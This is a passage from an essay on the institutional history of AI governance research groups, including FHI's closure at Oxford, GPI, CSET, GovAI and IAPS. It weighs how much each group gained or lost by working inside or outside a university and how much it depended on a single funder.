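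In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email, but some FHI staff thought the apology was badly judged. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. His staff asked about the institute's future and got no answer, because the university regarded this as a matter for the director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

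The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to FHI's closing statement, which 404 Media reproduced in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

Bostrom asked the university whether the email had played a part. It said no and blamed its own lack of capacity. An institution might say that in any case, but the order of events supports it. The freeze was already more than two years old in 2023, and a commenter on the EA Forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom Oxford had consulted about FHI's position, wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The email probably did lose FHI allies it might have used in 2023.

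Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. Sandberg gave a gentler explanation in remarks quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. He compared Oxford to a coral reef whose holes shelter colourful fish, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

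GovAI's own growth may have helped to produce the restrictions on it. A participant in the same discussion had heard that much of the friction arose because GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme hired many junior people, which the university disliked. Another participant replied that this was misleading or at best a small part of the story. The first account is only gossip, but it is plausible. If it is right, a smaller or slower-growing GovAI might have had an easier time at the Faculty.

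GovAI could hardly have built its present organisation inside FHI. If it had stayed, it would have spent more than two years needing special permission to recruit, and then would have had to find a new home in the spring of 2024.

### Why the Global Priorities Institute lasted longer

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how to do the most good, using philosophy, economics and later psychology. It belonged to the same Faculty as FHI, shared FHI's building after the pandemic and had some of the same donors. It closed fifteen months after FHI, having existed for seven years compared with FHI's nineteen.

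The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had better relations with Oxford, most likely because its work resembled what the Faculty already valued. GPI's *History of GPI* lists many papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *Philosophical Studies* and other journals that philosophers read for their own research. GPI also held named lectures in memory of Derek Parfit, one of Oxford's best-known philosophers. An appointment panel in the Faculty would have had little trouble judging GPI's work.

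Leadership probably helped too. GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher who had studied at the university and knew how it worked. Bostrom had also been at Oxford for years, but by most accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has described how much such attention could help. When he joined FHI in 2011, his colleagues saw the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the man monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help with a visa problem. Relations were much worse by FHI's last years, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests the Faculty had once been a workable host even for FHI.

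GPI also had outside help with its administration, but this can't be the whole explanation. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for operational costs through Effective Ventures, and later added £2,395,000, split between Effective Ventures and the university. FHI had received a smaller sum by the same route. Someone on the EA Forum suggested that GPI bypassed the Faculty by having an outside foundation hire its staff. A former FHI researcher replied that, as far as he knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees. If he was right, GPI hired through the same system that had not worked for FHI.

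Still, GPI's example would have been hard for GovAI to follow. The Faculty tolerated GPI partly because its aims were recognisably academic. GPI lists thirteen philosophy papers and other texts on the risks of AI, six of which appeared in journals. Only one of the thirteen, a submission to a UN body drafting a report on AI governance, was plainly written for policymakers. GPI's training programme for economists sent people to universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and Chicago, whereas GovAI's fellows often went to governments and AI companies.

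Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* with Anderljung, a GovAI researcher. The 2024 paper argued that controls on AI developers would not be enough. An Oxford philosopher could evidently work on AI policy with a GovAI researcher, as long as the work didn't require building a policy team in her Faculty.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without publishing a reason. Vivalt had written in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. She later resigned for personal reasons, leaving an acting director in charge. She said that money had become less freely available and that most research on GPI's questions was now done at other universities, which she considered a success. Effective Ventures, through which GPI received some of its operating money,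 was also winding down. Any of these, or the Faculty, might have contributed to the closure. GPI's closure therefore isn't evidence for either explanation, but it does weaken the idea that a more conventional GovAI would have been safe at Oxford indefinitely.

### Policy centres inside universities

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is evidence that a university can be a suitable host for AI policy work. Georgetown opened CSET in Washington in 2019 as part of its School of Foreign Service. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the center hired data scientists, translators and former officials alongside academics. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million for its first five years, about three times the maximum value of FHI's record award from the year before.

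CSET did from the start what GovAI was still working towards at Oxford. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, gave evidence on Chinese AI in 2019, as did Jeffrey Ding. By early 2021, more than two years before RP's AI team became IAPS, CSET's analysts had published detailed proposals for export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. Matheny left for the White House that year. CSET did all this within a university and before ChatGPT's release, so neither independence nor ChatGPT was necessary for this kind of work.

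The comparison isn't quite fair to Oxford, because CSET had far more money from the start and was close to the officials it wanted to advise. Probably more important, CSET's host is a school of foreign service, which trains diplomats and policy analysts, so appointing a former intelligence official made sense there in a way it wouldn't have in a philosophy faculty.

A commenter under *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford because he thought FHI had blurred the line between scientific inquiry and "activistic" research. His example was a paper that proposed a national institute for biological security. He agreed with the paper but said it didn't belong in a university. Someone else replied, correctly, that social scientists routinely make policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. This helps explain why the choice of faculty mattered, since colleagues in another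 discipline may see such work as campaigning.

Oxford itself provides the closest test, because it closed the institute where Ord had worked but still hosts AI governance research at the Oxford Martin School, a research and policy unit in its Social Sciences Division. Robert Trager, one of GovAI's researchers, became a director of the School's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Ough reports that Ord also works on AI governance at the School. Sandberg recalls that the School expected its researchers to be able to answer the question "so what?" and was happy to pay for policy outreach around the world.

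The initiative began after GovAI had left, when AI governance was a more respectable subject, so demand may have made Oxford more welcoming. It also started without FHI's history of quarrels. Even so, its existence considerably narrows the claim about the host, from universities in general to the Faculty of Philosophy, which was a bad place for a fast-growing policy team. GovAI might have done well in another department if one had been willing to take it in 2021 and the university had allowed Allan Dafoe to hold his second job.

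RP's AI team grew quickly inside RP, which supports the same narrower claim about hosts. A host that works on many causes needn't slow a team down if it has enough administrators and wants the team to grow.

### What the teams gave up

GovAI gave up the standing that came with being part of Oxford, a loss that worried Asya Bergal when she assessed its grant application in 2021. GovAI's applications, citations and access to governments all rose afterwards, so the loss can't have been crippling, though nobody knows how much more it might have achieved with the university's name. It kept some academic standing by working with people who had university posts, such as Trager and the economist Anton Korinek.

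Peer review is a more serious loss. Journals send a paper to specialists whom the author didn't choose and who may reject it. A think tank can ask for outside comments, but it decides which comments to accept and whether to publish. That control matters more in a small field whose members often cite, employ and advise one another. GovAI's researchers can still submit papers to journals, but their jobs no longer depend on it.

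The organisations' best defence for forgoing academic review is that it would have slowed their work, and Aird had made speed a priority in 2023. Speed is a good reason to send officials a quick briefing on a pending rule without independent review, but a weaker reason to publish a long report without it, especially if the report's conclusions will still matter in a few years.

A university can also protect people who disagree with the mission. While at GPI, David Thorstad published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes a well-known argument that AI will rapidly improve itself, and *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the case for spending heavily to prevent human extinction. Open Philanthropy was funding much of GPI at the time. A think tank that exists to reduce the risks of advanced AI has less reason to employ someone who thinks those risks are overstated, even if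 its managers are open-minded.

Most junior staff gave up little job security, because they'd had little at Oxford. FHI's contracts were short, and Open Philanthropy described the first research posts it funded at GPI as "early-career, non-tenured". Real security came from permanent posts elsewhere, which some professors had. Vivalt could return to Toronto after running GPI, and Korinek could advise GovAI without leaving the University of Virginia. An experienced academic without such a post would take a larger risk by joining GovAI or IAPS.

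### The same few funders

The critics' strongest argument is about funding. Both organisations have relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 Louise Matsakis warned lawmakers against listening only to think tanks with similar donors and similar worries. If Open Philanthropy prefers to fund people who take extreme risks from AI seriously, those people will write more of the reports that officials read, even if it gives them no instructions, and their agreement may look more independent than it is.

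The organisations' main reply is that they take no money from companies. Their rules address the influence of AI companies, which is a real danger, but not the critics' main concern, which is the influence of a foundation with strong views about AI. Neither organisation limits how much of its budget may come from one foundation, though GovAI at least accepts that it needs more donors.

This dependence developed inside Oxford, so leaving the host didn't cause it. According to Sandberg's figures, about 60 percent of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. FHI later won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. Then Open Philanthropy became its most important funder, with two large awards in 2017 and 2018.

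More varied funding could also constrain FHI's research. Sandberg writes that in the early years FHI sometimes had to study less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". Amlin's money, for example, was tied to research on insurance. He welcomed Open Philanthropy because its aims matched FHI's and it left the researchers free to choose their subjects. The critics object to how closely those aims matched. Both views are reasonable, since a sympathetic donor gives researchers more freedom within a shared outlook but less reason to question it.

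GPI's funding was similar. Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant of about $3.1 million, $3.3 million more in both 2020 and 2021, and two later awards for operations, for a total of roughly $15 million. CSET also began with Open Philanthropy money. A team that stayed at a university could therefore be just as dependent on one donor, although it had a better chance of public research grants, and its university would probably keep employing its tenured staff if the donor left.

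For IAPS, the risk extends to its sponsor, RP. In 2024, Open Philanthropy made a joint grant of $2.1 million to RP and IAPS. If Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about RP as a whole, IAPS could have lost income just as RP, which ran its payroll, was cutting costs. Legal separation would protect IAPS from RP's difficulties, but IAPS would still need the funding.

### How strong the evidence is

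The table rates the evidence that each change came from leaving the host rather than from demand, money or changes already under way. For IAPS, "leaving" means taking a new name and separate identity in 2023, since RP remained its legal host.

| | GovAI | IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| **Staffing** | Strong up to 2023. GovAI created new kinds of post before ChatGPT, while FHI had money for researchers and couldn't recruit them. Weak for later growth, when demand and funding rose sharply. | Very weak. The team had grown to 12 as a department of RP, and RP remained the employer after the launch. |
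| **Output** | Moderate for the kind of work, because GovAI could set up a Policy Team. Weak for the amount, which was already rising at Oxford. | Very weak. The team chose its new priorities under its old name, and had begun work on the subjects of its first four reports before the launch. |
| **Audience** | Weak. FHI and GovAI reached governments from Oxford, and interest from officials grew most in 2023. Having dedicated policy staff probably helped. | Weak to moderate. A name that officials understood may have helped, but nobody has tested this, and IAPS hired its senior former officials at least a year later. |
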